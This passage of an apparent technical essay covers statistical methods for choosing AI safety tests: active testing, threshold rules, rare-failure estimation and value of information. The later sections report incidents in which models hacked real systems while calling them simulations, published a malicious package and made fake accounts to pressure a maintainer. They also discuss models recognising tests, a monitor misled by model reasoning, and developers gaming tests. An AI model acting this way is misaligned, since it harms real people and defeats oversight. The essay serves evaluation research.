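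R² measures the share of the variation between models that the predictions explain. One rule picks benchmarks that are similar to as many of the others as possible. Under this rule, R² was 0.31 lower for new HELM-Lite models than in the control, after adjusting for the new models' different average. The drop was similar for every other rule, so a better criterion would not have solved the problem.

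Li and colleagues tested how well the methods worked on new kinds of model by training on models from one group of developers and testing on models from another. On HELM-Lite, they trained on proprietary models such as GPT-4 and tested on open ones such as LLaMA. On AlpacaEval, they did the reverse. The learned policy still gave the best estimates, but it needed more questions to reach the same accuracy as it had without this change in models. Fixed subsets of questions chosen from the training models' scores did badly.

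They also tested the methods on new questions by hiding all earlier results for 15 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The learned policy was again the best method, though less accurate than when it had earlier results for every subject.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues had more success with stronger models. They tested on the ten best models on each benchmark, left out the next 20%, and learned only from the weaker ones. Choosing questions by information still gave lower errors than choosing at random wherever the weaker models' results distinguished the questions well enough. This is the best evidence so far that the approach can work on models stronger than those it learned from. But the strong models answered the same kinds of question as the weak ones, and most were questions that some weak models could already answer.

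Dangerous capabilities may not appear so gradually. If no earlier model has broken into a cyber range, a surrogate that starts from earlier averages will predict that the new model will fail too. It will also treat all unsolved ranges alike, because their past results are identical. If the new model then succeeded on one of them, the surrogate's predicted chance of success would rise for all of them, including some that are far harder.

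A team can check for this before it relies on a surrogate. It can leave out the most recent model with full results, let the surrogate choose 20 tests for that model, and see how well it predicts the rest. Li and colleagues similarly trained on older models and tested on the most recent ones. If the predictions are poor for one kind of test, the team should run those tests directly, as Ling and colleagues advise for any part of a benchmark suite that the other parts don't predict reliably.

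## The case for aiming at an average, a threshold or a rare failure instead

People mostly use mutual information and IMSPE to learn the whole response surface, meaning how the result varies over every input in the target set. Safety evaluators seldom need that much, and usually want to know how frequently a system fails overall, whether a capability exceeds a limit, or how likely a rare and serious failure is. Each of these aims has methods designed for it, and evaluators who use them may choose quite different tests.

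### An average failure rate

Suppose a team has 300 safety tests and suspects that 60 of them are harder than the rest. The system fails 50% of runs on those 60 and 5% of runs on the other 240, so its average failure rate is 14%. A rule that favours tests with uncertain results will select the suspect tests more often than their 20% share of the list. If half of the team's 20 runs go to them, the plain average of the results will be about 27.5%, nearly double the true rate.

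Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, correct this bias with importance weights. Instead of always running the test with the highest score, they draw tests at random with unequal probabilities, and they give more weight to results from tests that the draw was unlikely to pick. In the example, the draw picks each suspect test 2.5 times as often as an equal lottery would, so its result gets a weight of 0.4. Results from the other 240 tests get a weight of 1.6. The expected value of the weighted average is then correct:

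0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.14

When the team never repeats a test, the weights have to change slightly as the list shrinks. If it runs M of N tests and draws the mth one with probability q, the weight of that result is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

If every remaining test is equally likely to be selected, every weight is 1. A bad surrogate makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided every remaining test has some chance of selection. If a team instead uses the surrogate's predictions to fill in the missing results, a bad surrogate can bias the estimate.

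Kossen and colleagues recommend drawing each test with a probability proportional to its expected loss, which for a pass-or-fail test is its chance of failure, pᵢ. This turns out to be a poor choice when every result is uncertain. If R is the average failure rate and the team may repeat tests, the variance of the estimate is

(Σ pᵢ/(N²qᵢ) − R²) / M

Drawing tests with probabilities proportional to pᵢ gives a variance of (R − R²)/M, the same as drawing them with equal probabilities. The occasional failure among the seldom-drawn tests gets such a large weight that it cancels the benefit of drawing likely failures more often. The variance is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

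A team can avoid weights on individual results by dividing its tests into groups. It runs a fixed number of random tests from each group, then weights each group's average by the group's size. Neyman allocation makes the number of runs in a group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Here the products are 60 × 0.50 = 30 for the suspect tests and 240 × 0.22 = 52 for the others, so the team would run 7 suspect tests and 13 others. The table compares the options, ignoring the small gain from never repeating a test.

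| How the team chooses 20 runs | Runs on the 60 suspect tests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 on average | 7.8 |
| Weighted draw, proportional to the chance of failure | 14 on average | 7.8 |
| Weighted draw, half from each group | 10 on average | 6.5 |
| Weighted draw, proportional to its square root | 9 on average | 6.4 |
| Groups, proportional to size | 4 | 6.6 |
| Groups, Neyman allocation | 7 | 6.1 |

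Random choice would need 32 runs to match Neyman allocation with 20. But Neyman allocation requires the team to guess the standard deviations. If the team assumed that the 240 ordinary tests never fail, it would leave them out and miss 12 of the 42 failures expected from running every test once.

For image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues found that active testing needed about a quarter as many labelled images as random choice on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. Choosing images by the tested classifier's own uncertainty sometimes did worse than random choice, probably because the classifier was overconfident. Mutual information did worse than the entropy of the predicted result. It excludes uncertainty from noise, but noisy results still affect the average loss the team is trying to estimate.

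In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied importance weights to language models. Their surrogate was another language model, often smaller than the one under test, which predicted the correct answers after seeing a few labelled examples. On four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the squared error was typically 25% to 50% lower (median 32%) than when examples were chosen at random. The method failed on one task where the strongest surrogate kept picking examples with wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the model's loss was highest, 75% were mislabelled. A safety team with an unreliable judge could have the same problem.

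Results were worse when the models wrote whole answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that importance weights then did no better than random choice. If the surrogate is confident about a question that the tested model gets wrong, that one failure can dominate the estimate. Part of the difference between the two studies may also arise because Berrada and colleagues reported the median squared error over repeated trials, which hides an occasional huge error, while Liu and colleagues reported the mean.

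Liu and colleagues used Neyman allocation instead. A weaker model answered every question ten times, and the program grouped the questions by how much those answers differed in meaning. It then estimated each group's standard deviation from how often the answers agreed. To reach the same accuracy as random choice, the method needed 144 labels instead of 200 on one benchmark, 266 instead of 340 on another, 22 instead of 30 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and 68 instead of 80 on questions about images, an average of 22.9% fewer labels.

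Liu and colleagues deliberately make the allocation cautious by adding 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation. A pass-or-fail result can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so a question in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be selected as one in the most certain group. This limits both the harm from a misleading surrogate and the possible gain. For a team with 20 runs, a saving of 22.9% is four or five runs. To get it, the team would first have to run a weaker model 3,000 times on its 300 tests, which is reasonable for short questions but not for cyber ranges. None of the benchmarks was about safety.

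### Whether a capability exceeds a limit

A release policy might require extra safeguards if a model's score exceeds a limit. The team then needs to know which side of the limit the score is on, and a precise estimate is of little use if the score is far from the limit.

Picheny and colleagues adapted IMSPE to this aim in 2010 by giving more weight to targets whose predicted results are near the limit. One natural weight is the surrogate's probability density at the limit. In the token-budget example, suppose the limit is a score of 1 and the targets are x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Plain IMSPE selects x = 4 whatever the first two results were. With the new weights, the team would still run x = 4 after results of −0.4 and 0.8. After results of 1.5 and −2.0, the surrogate already puts the probability that the score at x = 4 is below the limit at more than 99%, so the team would run x = 2, which is only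 slightly better than repeating x = 1 under this criterion. The team therefore has to see each result before choosing the next test, even if it knows every hyperparameter.

Stepwise uncertainty reduction aims directly at classification mistakes. If the limit is T, the surrogate's chance of putting target t on the wrong side is

Φ(−|m(t) − T| / √v(t))

The sum of these chances is the expected number of mistakes across the four budgets. It is 0.54 after the first pair of results and 0.16 after the second. The rule picks the test expected to lower this sum the most.

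A simpler kind of rule scores each candidate only by its own possible results. Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016) describe one in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours* and apply it to a simulator of volcanic flows, to find which eruption volumes and friction angles would produce a flow one metre high at a critical location. After 32 runs, the rule selected a point near the predicted boundary where the surrogate was still quite uncertain.

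Letham and colleagues tested whether such local rules are good enough when results are only pass or fail. Their exact formula for the chance that a pass rate is below the limit let them calculate local and global versions of both stepwise uncertainty reduction and mutual information. A local version considers only how the next result would change the classification at the tested input, while a global version sums the changes over all inputs. They also proposed a global rule that picks the test expected to most change the estimated size of the region below the limit.

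They compared these rules with evenly spread points on simulated problems, repeating each series 280 times. Local mutual information was among the best methods with two inputs, but did worse than evenly spread points with six or eight. Global mutual information and the region-size rule did best on these larger problems, while global stepwise uncertainty reduction was less consistent. The local rules again failed to beat evenly spread points on a simulated problem based on human vision, where the "true" answers came from a surrogate fitted to 1,000 responses from one person.

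The local rules did badly because, like the maximum-variance rule, they kept testing the edges of the input space. In the problem with six inputs, 99% of the tests chosen by local mutual information were near an edge, compared with 80% for the global version and 47% for evenly spread points. Because pass-or-fail results are so noisy, uncertainty at an edge falls slowly and the rule keeps testing there. An AI evaluation with inputs for the task, model, scaffold and token budget is between the small and large problems in size, so a global rule is the safer choice.

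### Finding a failure and knowing how common it is

If the team wants to find the worst failure, it can use Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the input with the highest result. With y₊ as the highest result so far, a common rule selects the input with the largest expected improvement:

EI(x) = √v(x) φ(u) + (m(x) − y₊) Φ(u), where u = (m(x) − y₊)/√v(x)

φ is the standard normal density. The first term favours uncertain inputs, and the second favours inputs with high predictions.

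Bingham and colleagues used this rule to find the best place for a tidal turbine. The best of 20 starting runs produced 109.7 megawatts, and the next run was at the best of all 533 sites, which produced 159.7. The surrogate had predicted 123.5 for that site, with a standard error of 5.67, so the true value was 6.4 standard errors above the prediction. The search succeeded even though the surrogate's probabilities were badly wrong. A safety team could likewise find a serious failure quickly without learning how likely such failures are.

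Automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes prompts meant to make another fail, has a similar limitation. If 10 of 1,000 such prompts succeed, that doesn't mean ordinary users would see a 1% failure rate, because the red team chose its prompts to cause failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method for estimating probabilities from a search over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest events, and then estimates their probability as zero.

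Passing every test doesn't show that the failure rate is zero either. If a system passes n independent tests drawn at random from the conditions of use, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Twenty passes leave a bound of about 15% (13.9% by the exact formula), and 300 passes leave 1%. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, the team would need about 30,000 passes, which would cost $5 million at $168 a run. If the tests are near-duplicates, or if a criterion chose them, the bound doesn't apply.

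Researchers with access to a model's weights can estimate how often rare failures occur from fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws responses from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. It then weights each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the altered one, which is the same principle as active testing. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

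They also showed how much testing a single response per request can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, a judge flagged 1.6% of the responses as harmful. When the model gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, the judge flagged at least one for 74% of the requests. Some of these flags could be errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. But the same judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests with another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%.

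The weights can still make the estimate unstable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model seldom produces some of the original's possible failures, those failures get extremely large weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model. They pause partway through a batch of responses, copy some of those that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to match. For a failure with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version based only on how harmful each partial response already was did worse than ordinary sampling.

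The advantage of weighted-ensemble sampling is that a team can reuse its samples if it later widens its definition of failure. In one test of such reuse, the estimated failure rate was 58% too low with Angell and colleagues' method and off by 1% to 14% with the weighted ensemble.

All these estimates are for a fixed prompt, but Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how likely the worst prompt is to cause a failure in a much larger set of prompts than they tested. They estimate each prompt's chance p of causing a failure and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

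For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Increasing the number of prompts tenfold then divides −ln p by 1.5, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 12.9% for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten.

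The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which would not hold for an attacker who learns from each attempt. They also need at least 100 prompts, with a reasonable estimate of p for each, so a team that can do only 20 agent runs can't use this method.

### When more information can't change the decision

Averages, limits and failure rates matter mainly because someone has to make a decision. The value of information measures how much a test is expected to improve that decision. If L(a) is the loss from taking action a, the value of test x is

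V(x) = minₐ E[L(a)] − E[minₐ E[L(a) | y]]

The first term is the expected loss if the team decides now, and the second is the expected loss if it first sees the result y. A test that can't change the decision has zero value.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new system is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system would cost $100 million, while delaying release to add safeguards would cost $10 million whether or not the system is dangerous. The company should therefore delay unless the chance of danger falls below 10%. It can run one of two tests. On the broad test, a dangerous system fails 80% of the time and a safe one fails 30% of the time. On the strict test, a dangerous system always fails and a safe one fails 80% of the time.

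| | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Information about danger (bits) | 0.159 | 0.079 |
| Expected fall in the variance of danger (1 or 0) | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 10.9% | 0% |
| Value of the test | $0 | $1.4 million |

Mutual information and IMSPE both select the broad test. But even if the system passes that test, the chance of danger is still above 10%, so the company delays release whatever the result. The system usually fails the strict test, and the company still delays, but 14% of the time the system passes and the company saves $10 million by releasing it immediately.

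Looking only one test ahead can undervalue a test, though. One run of the broad test is worthless here, but two runs are together worth about $2.4 million, because two passes would lower the chance of danger to 3.4%. (Two runs of the strict test would be worth slightly more, at $2.5 million.)

A team that has set a risk limit has already partly answered the usual objection, that teams can't put a number on the harm from a dangerous release. Delaying whenever the chance of danger is above 10% makes sense only if a dangerous release is about ten times as bad as a delay, and this ratio is enough to rank the tests.

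### Aiming the two criteria at narrower targets

Supporters of mutual information and IMSPE can reply that the team chooses the target, so neither criterion has to cover the whole surface. This works well for an average. If the target is a single Gaussian average, both criteria select the same test, as in the *BayesAME* trials described earlier. The estimate still relies on the surrogate, so a team that distrusts its surrogate should use it only to form groups or set sampling probabilities.

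The same reply applies to thresholds. IMSPE weighted toward a threshold is still a form of IMSPE, and global mutual information was one of the two most reliable rules in Letham and colleagues' experiments.

The case is less convincing for rare failures. A team can make the failure rate its target, but choosing a different test from a list doesn't make a one-in-a-million failure easier to observe. The methods that help with rare failures either change how the model produces its responses or extrapolate from many prompts, and mutual information and integrated prediction error do neither.

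When an experiment is meant to inform a decision, the target could be the best action. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information this way to find the best of several language models. Its rule selects the questions on which the models most likely to be best differ most in their answers. On each of 23 datasets, the rule needed fewer labelled answers than the best alternative, by up to 81.8%.

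In the release example, though, changing the target doesn't help. The right action depends only on whether the system is dangerous, so a test gives exactly as much information about the right action as about the danger, and mutual information still selects the broad test. To see that the strict test is better, the company has to consider that a dangerous release is ten times as bad as a delay.

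## What happens when the tested system responds to being tested

Geologists and engineers can usually measure something without changing it, but an AI system may behave differently because it is being tested. If it does, a team that chooses experiments using mutual information or IMSPE could end up predicting test results very well but behaviour in deployment (ordinary use after release) poorly.

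A system can respond to being tested in three ways. It may recognise a test and act differently. Its developers may have trained it on similar tests, so that it does better on them than elsewhere. Or the developers may patch the failures that tests reveal, so that earlier results apply only to the unpatched version.

### How often systems recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured evaluation awareness. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Across random pairs of one test and one real interaction, the best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave the test the higher probability 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%.

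A model may recognise a test when asked but still behave as it would anywhere else, so Anthropic's audits look for an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

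The objection in that essay is that Anthropic gives little idea of the size or even the direction of the effect. Both matter for interpreting a test. Let w be the share of runs in which awareness affects the system's behaviour, a its failure rate in those runs and b its failure rate in the others. Then

test failure rate = wa + (1 − w)b

Suppose a system fails 2% of the time when it is aware of being tested (a) and 20% of the time when it isn't (b). If the share of tests in which it is aware (w) rose from 32% to 43%, its failure rate in tests would fall from 14.2% to 12.3%, although it would be no safer in ordinary use. If the system instead failed more often when aware, the rate would rise.

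A team could estimate how much being tested changes a system's behavior by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test. It would need about 430 runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%. At $168 a run, the 860 runs would cost about $145,000.

AISI's tests of whether models continue an act of sabotage have a similar problem. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution because evaluation awareness is increasing and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. We can't tell from the rates alone whether Opus 4.7 is less inclined to sabotage or better at recognising these tests.

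### When belief changed and behaviour did not

Accidents during hacking exercises provide more direct evidence about behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

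Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation while it worked on its task. Anthropic showed the outputs Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited points. The table shows how often the models continued towards the real target.

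| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns that carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
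| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | A thought, inserted into its reasoning, that the target was real | 0% |

In the second row, the signs of a real system made Mythos 5 more likely to say the target might be real (88% of reruns, up from about 11%), but they hardly changed its actions. Opus 4.7 already believed its target was a real company, and it responded to evidence about permission. Only plain statements reliably stopped the models, and even then, in 22% of reruns, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

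These results show that changing a model's stated beliefs may have little effect on its behavior. But all the reruns began partway through a task, so they don't show that belief never matters. Mythos 5 tended strongly to continue whatever it was doing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when it was the latest thing in the transcript, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

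In a separate incident in July 2026, UK AISI was testing models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably real. It still treated the developers there as part of the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was still unsure in August how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional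 scenario.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. That seems to conflict with the zeros in Anthropic's table, but the wording and timing of such statements clearly matter a lot.

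Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5's output included the same excuse when it was acting on the real internet. A pass is less trustworthy than a failure, since a model that behaves well because it has detected a test may not behave well elsewhere.

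Here the belief in a simulation went with worse behaviour, whereas researchers usually worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in every one of those runs it treated at least part of the situation as fake. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such an action in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, these rates may overstate how often the models would act this way on a real network.

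Newer models also did better in AISI's scenario, but they more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. More runs of the same scenario would measure each model's attack rate more precisely, but they would not show which explanation is right.

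### Training on tests and patching failures

Training can narrow or widen the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in deployment. Anthropic trains models on tasks that it has made impossible and rewards them for accepting failure. It compared the released version of Mythos 5 with a version trained on more of these tasks. Both came from the same checkpoint midway through training. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more of these tasks averaged 2.8, the released version 4.1 and the checkpoint 5.2.

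The tasks resemble the hacking exercises in which the models had gone wrong, so part of the improvement could be specific to such exercises. But biased reasoning had already fallen in the newest models before Anthropic began to track it closely, which suggests a broader improvement, because the developers weren't training against that measure. However, Anthropic built the 12 scenarios for measuring biased reasoning by looking for situations in which Mythos 5 and other production models reasoned badly. A new model with different weaknesses would tend to look better on these scenarios even if it were no better overall.

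Training on simulations can also teach a system to mistake real use for a test. Anthropic suspects that its models are inclined to conclude they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, concentrated in certain computer-use tasks, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake.

Patching causes a different problem for the surrogate. Suppose the system fails one test in a family of 29 near-identical hacking tests from the earlier example, then passes it after the developers train the system on it. A surrogate that assumes high correlation within the family will predict that the system now passes the other 28 too. Both criteria will therefore give those 28 tests low scores, although they are the most likely to show whether the patch fixed only the test used in training.

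One remedy is to make the system's version an input to the surrogate, with a correlation between versions below 1. Results from before the patch then count for less, which gives the team a reason to test again. The team should pick the new test at random from those the developers didn't use, so that the patch isn't checked against its own training data.

### A limit that more tests cannot pass

Let T be the system's average behaviour on some kind of test and D its average behaviour in deployment. Suppose the surrogate treats them as jointly normal, with correlation ρ. If the team ran so many tests that it knew T exactly, the variance of D would still be

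Var(D | T) = (1 − ρ²) Var(D)

and the team would have obtained

I(D; T) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

nats of information about deployment. With ρ = 0.6, 64% of the original variance remains and the information is capped at 0.223 nats. The standard deviation falls by only a fifth.

The table shows how quickly a team approaches this limit if each run's noise variance equals the initial variance of T. After n runs, the remaining share of the variance is 1/(n + 1) for T and 1 − ρ²n/(n + 1) for D.

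| Runs | Variance left, tests | Variance left, deployment | Information about tests (nats) | Information about deployment (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 0.35 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 17% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.178 |
| 20 | 5% | 66% | 1.52 | 0.210 |
| 100 | 1% | 64% | 2.31 | 0.220 |

Going from 5 runs to 20 adds 0.63 nats of information about the tests but only 0.03 about deployment. A team that applies either criterion to test results will see steady progress. Switching criteria wouldn't help, since both rank experiments the same way for a single Gaussian target. The team has to change the target from T to D.

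Realism becomes very valuable when D is the target. Suppose a more realistic kind of test has a correlation of 0.9 with deployment and is as noisy as the ordinary kind. One run would leave 59.5% of the variance of D, less than would remain after any number of ordinary tests. The realistic run would cost $168, but once the team had reached the limit of what ordinary tests can reveal about D, making those tests cheaper would not close the gap.

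Different kinds of test can also complement each other. Suppose behaviour in each of two kinds has a correlation of 0.6 with behaviour in deployment, and the two are artificial in unrelated ways. Knowing behaviour in one kind exactly would leave 64% of the variance in deployment behaviour unexplained, and knowing both would leave 47%. But if the system recognises both as tests and responds in the same way, their errors are correlated and the second kind adds much less.

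The correlation ρ depends on what the team knows as well as how the system behaves. If a system failed exactly twice as often in deployment as in tests, and the team knew this, ρ would be 1 and the tests would be perfectly informative. A gap between the two failure rates lowers ρ only if the team is uncertain about its size.

To estimate ρ, the team needs results from deployment. If it had ten tasks with reliable results from both tests and deployment, and found a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. The share of variance that tests can't remove could then be between 20% and 100%. With 50 tasks and the same correlation, the interval for ρ would still run from 0.39 to 0.75.

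Serious failures are hard to find even in very large records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no comparably severe incidents beyond the four it already knew about. Automated monitors can also miss such failures. In the worst incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid that reasoning from it.

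### Simulators and reality

Engineers have long had to predict a real process from a simulator that is somewhat wrong. The standard approach is the model that Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2001, which Zhu and Hainy used in the experiments described earlier. With deployment in the place of the physical process and tests in the place of the simulator, it is

deployment result at x = c(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

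test result at x = c(x, t)

Here c is the behaviour that tests can reveal, and δ is the discrepancy, a second Gaussian process with its own kernel. The simulator's settings are t, and θ is the unknown value of t that best matches reality. For an AI evaluation, t might describe how closely the simulated network resembles a real one.

The limit on ρ follows from the covariances. Let k_c and k_δ be the kernels of c and δ. The covariance between two deployment results is k_c + k_δ (plus noise if they are the same run). The covariance between two tests, or between a test and a deployment result, is k_c. Test results have no covariance with δ, so tests can't reduce the uncertainty about δ. If c has a variance of 1 at every input, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a discrepancy δ with a variance of 1.78.

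Observing deployment can reduce the variance below this limit, both at the observed input and at similar ones. In the token-budget example, suppose the team already knows c exactly and the discrepancy has a lengthscale of 1. The team then observes one deployment result at a hundred million tokens (x = 4), with a noise variance of 0.1. The remaining variance at that budget falls from 64% of its original value to 3%. At a billion tokens (x = 5) it falls to 42%, and at 100,000 (x = 1) it stays at 64%.

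Koermer and colleagues consider the case most like safety evaluation, in which experiments on the real system are too dangerous, too expensive or unethical. For example, researchers can't infect people to improve a model of an epidemic, but they can infect simulated people. Koermer and colleagues derive an IMSPE formula that chooses simulator runs for their effect on predictions of the real process. The formula spreads the runs over x but concentrates t near the current best estimate of θ. A safety team could similarly vary its tasks while keeping the test environment close to the one that has best matched deployment so far.

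AI systems are in some ways harder to evaluate than ordinary simulators, but in both cases different combinations of θ and δ can explain the same data. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time in tests and 8% in deployment. The tests may contain too few hard tasks, which the team can correct, or the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. A few deployment results can't distinguish between these explanations.

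The model also assumes that δ is independent of c. That may be wrong for AI systems, because more capable ones may be better at recognising tests, so the discrepancy could be largest where capability is highest. The gap between an AI system's test results and its behaviour in deployment may also depend on which tests people expect, whereas a simulator's error doesn't depend on which runs an engineer chooses.

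### When the correlation depends on the testing plan

Suppose tests from every family start with a correlation of 0.8 with deployment, so they leave at least 36% of the variance. An evaluator announces that it will always use the same five families. The developers concentrate on those five, and their correlation with deployment drops to 0.3, so tests from them now leave at least 91% of the variance. If the surrogate still uses 0.8, the evaluator will keep selecting these tests, and the calculated error will be far smaller than the true error.

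In *Optimal Adaptive Testing* (2018), the economists Deb and Stewart consider an examiner who sets an agent a series of tasks, each of which may depend on earlier results. The agent knows its own ability and chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximise its chance of passing. The examiner sees only whether the agent succeeds or fails at each task.

Deb and Stewart prove that the examiner should always use the most informative task if, roughly, every agent who deserves to pass is better at every task than every agent who deserves to fail. Otherwise, a less informative task can be strictly better. The choice of tasks affects the agent's effort as well as the information in its results, and an adaptive plan may reward a poor early result with an easier path later.

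Tests of general competence may satisfy the condition, but tests of dangerous capabilities reverse it, because the systems that should be released are the ones worse at hacking. A high score proves that a system has the ability, but a low score could come from lack of ability or lack of effort. A surrogate that treats high and low scores as equally reliable will therefore be too confident about low ones.

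The incidents described above show little sign of such strategy. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. But the developers plainly have an interest in the system passing, so Deb and Stewart's model could apply to them even if the system has no strategy.

Randomised inspection is the usual answer when the inspected party can prepare. Let g be what a developer gains by neglecting a weakness that no test finds, L what it loses if a test does find it, and q the chance that the relevant test is run. Neglect doesn't pay if

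qL ≥ (1 − q)g, or q ≥ g/(g + L)

If an evaluator draws 20 of 300 tests at random, each test has a 6.7% chance (q) of being run, so the loss has to be at least 14 times the gain. If the system knows a fixed list of 20 tests in advance, q is zero for the other 280, and no loss is large enough to deter it on those.

Both criteria make a team's choice of experiments easy to predict. With fixed hyperparameters, anyone with the same surrogate and candidates can work out the whole plan before the team runs anything. The team could be less predictable by choosing at random among the best few candidates. In the token-budget example with four targets, choosing at random between x = 2 and x = 4 would lower IMSPE by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.154 for always running x = 4, so the team would give up almost a fifth of the improvement.

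Mixing tests into ordinary use at random can also make them harder for the system to recognise. A model with an 83% score in Needham and colleagues' study might correctly classify about 75% of tests and misclassify 25% of real sessions as tests. If one session in 1,000 were a test, only 0.3% of the sessions it classified as tests would actually be tests. That share would rise to about 50% if the model correctly classified 99% of tests and misclassified only 0.1% of real sessions. Random timing therefore gives little protection against a system that can distinguish tests from real use very accurately. A cyber range that takes 15 hours is also hard to disguise as ordinary use.

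### Realistic tests and held-back tests

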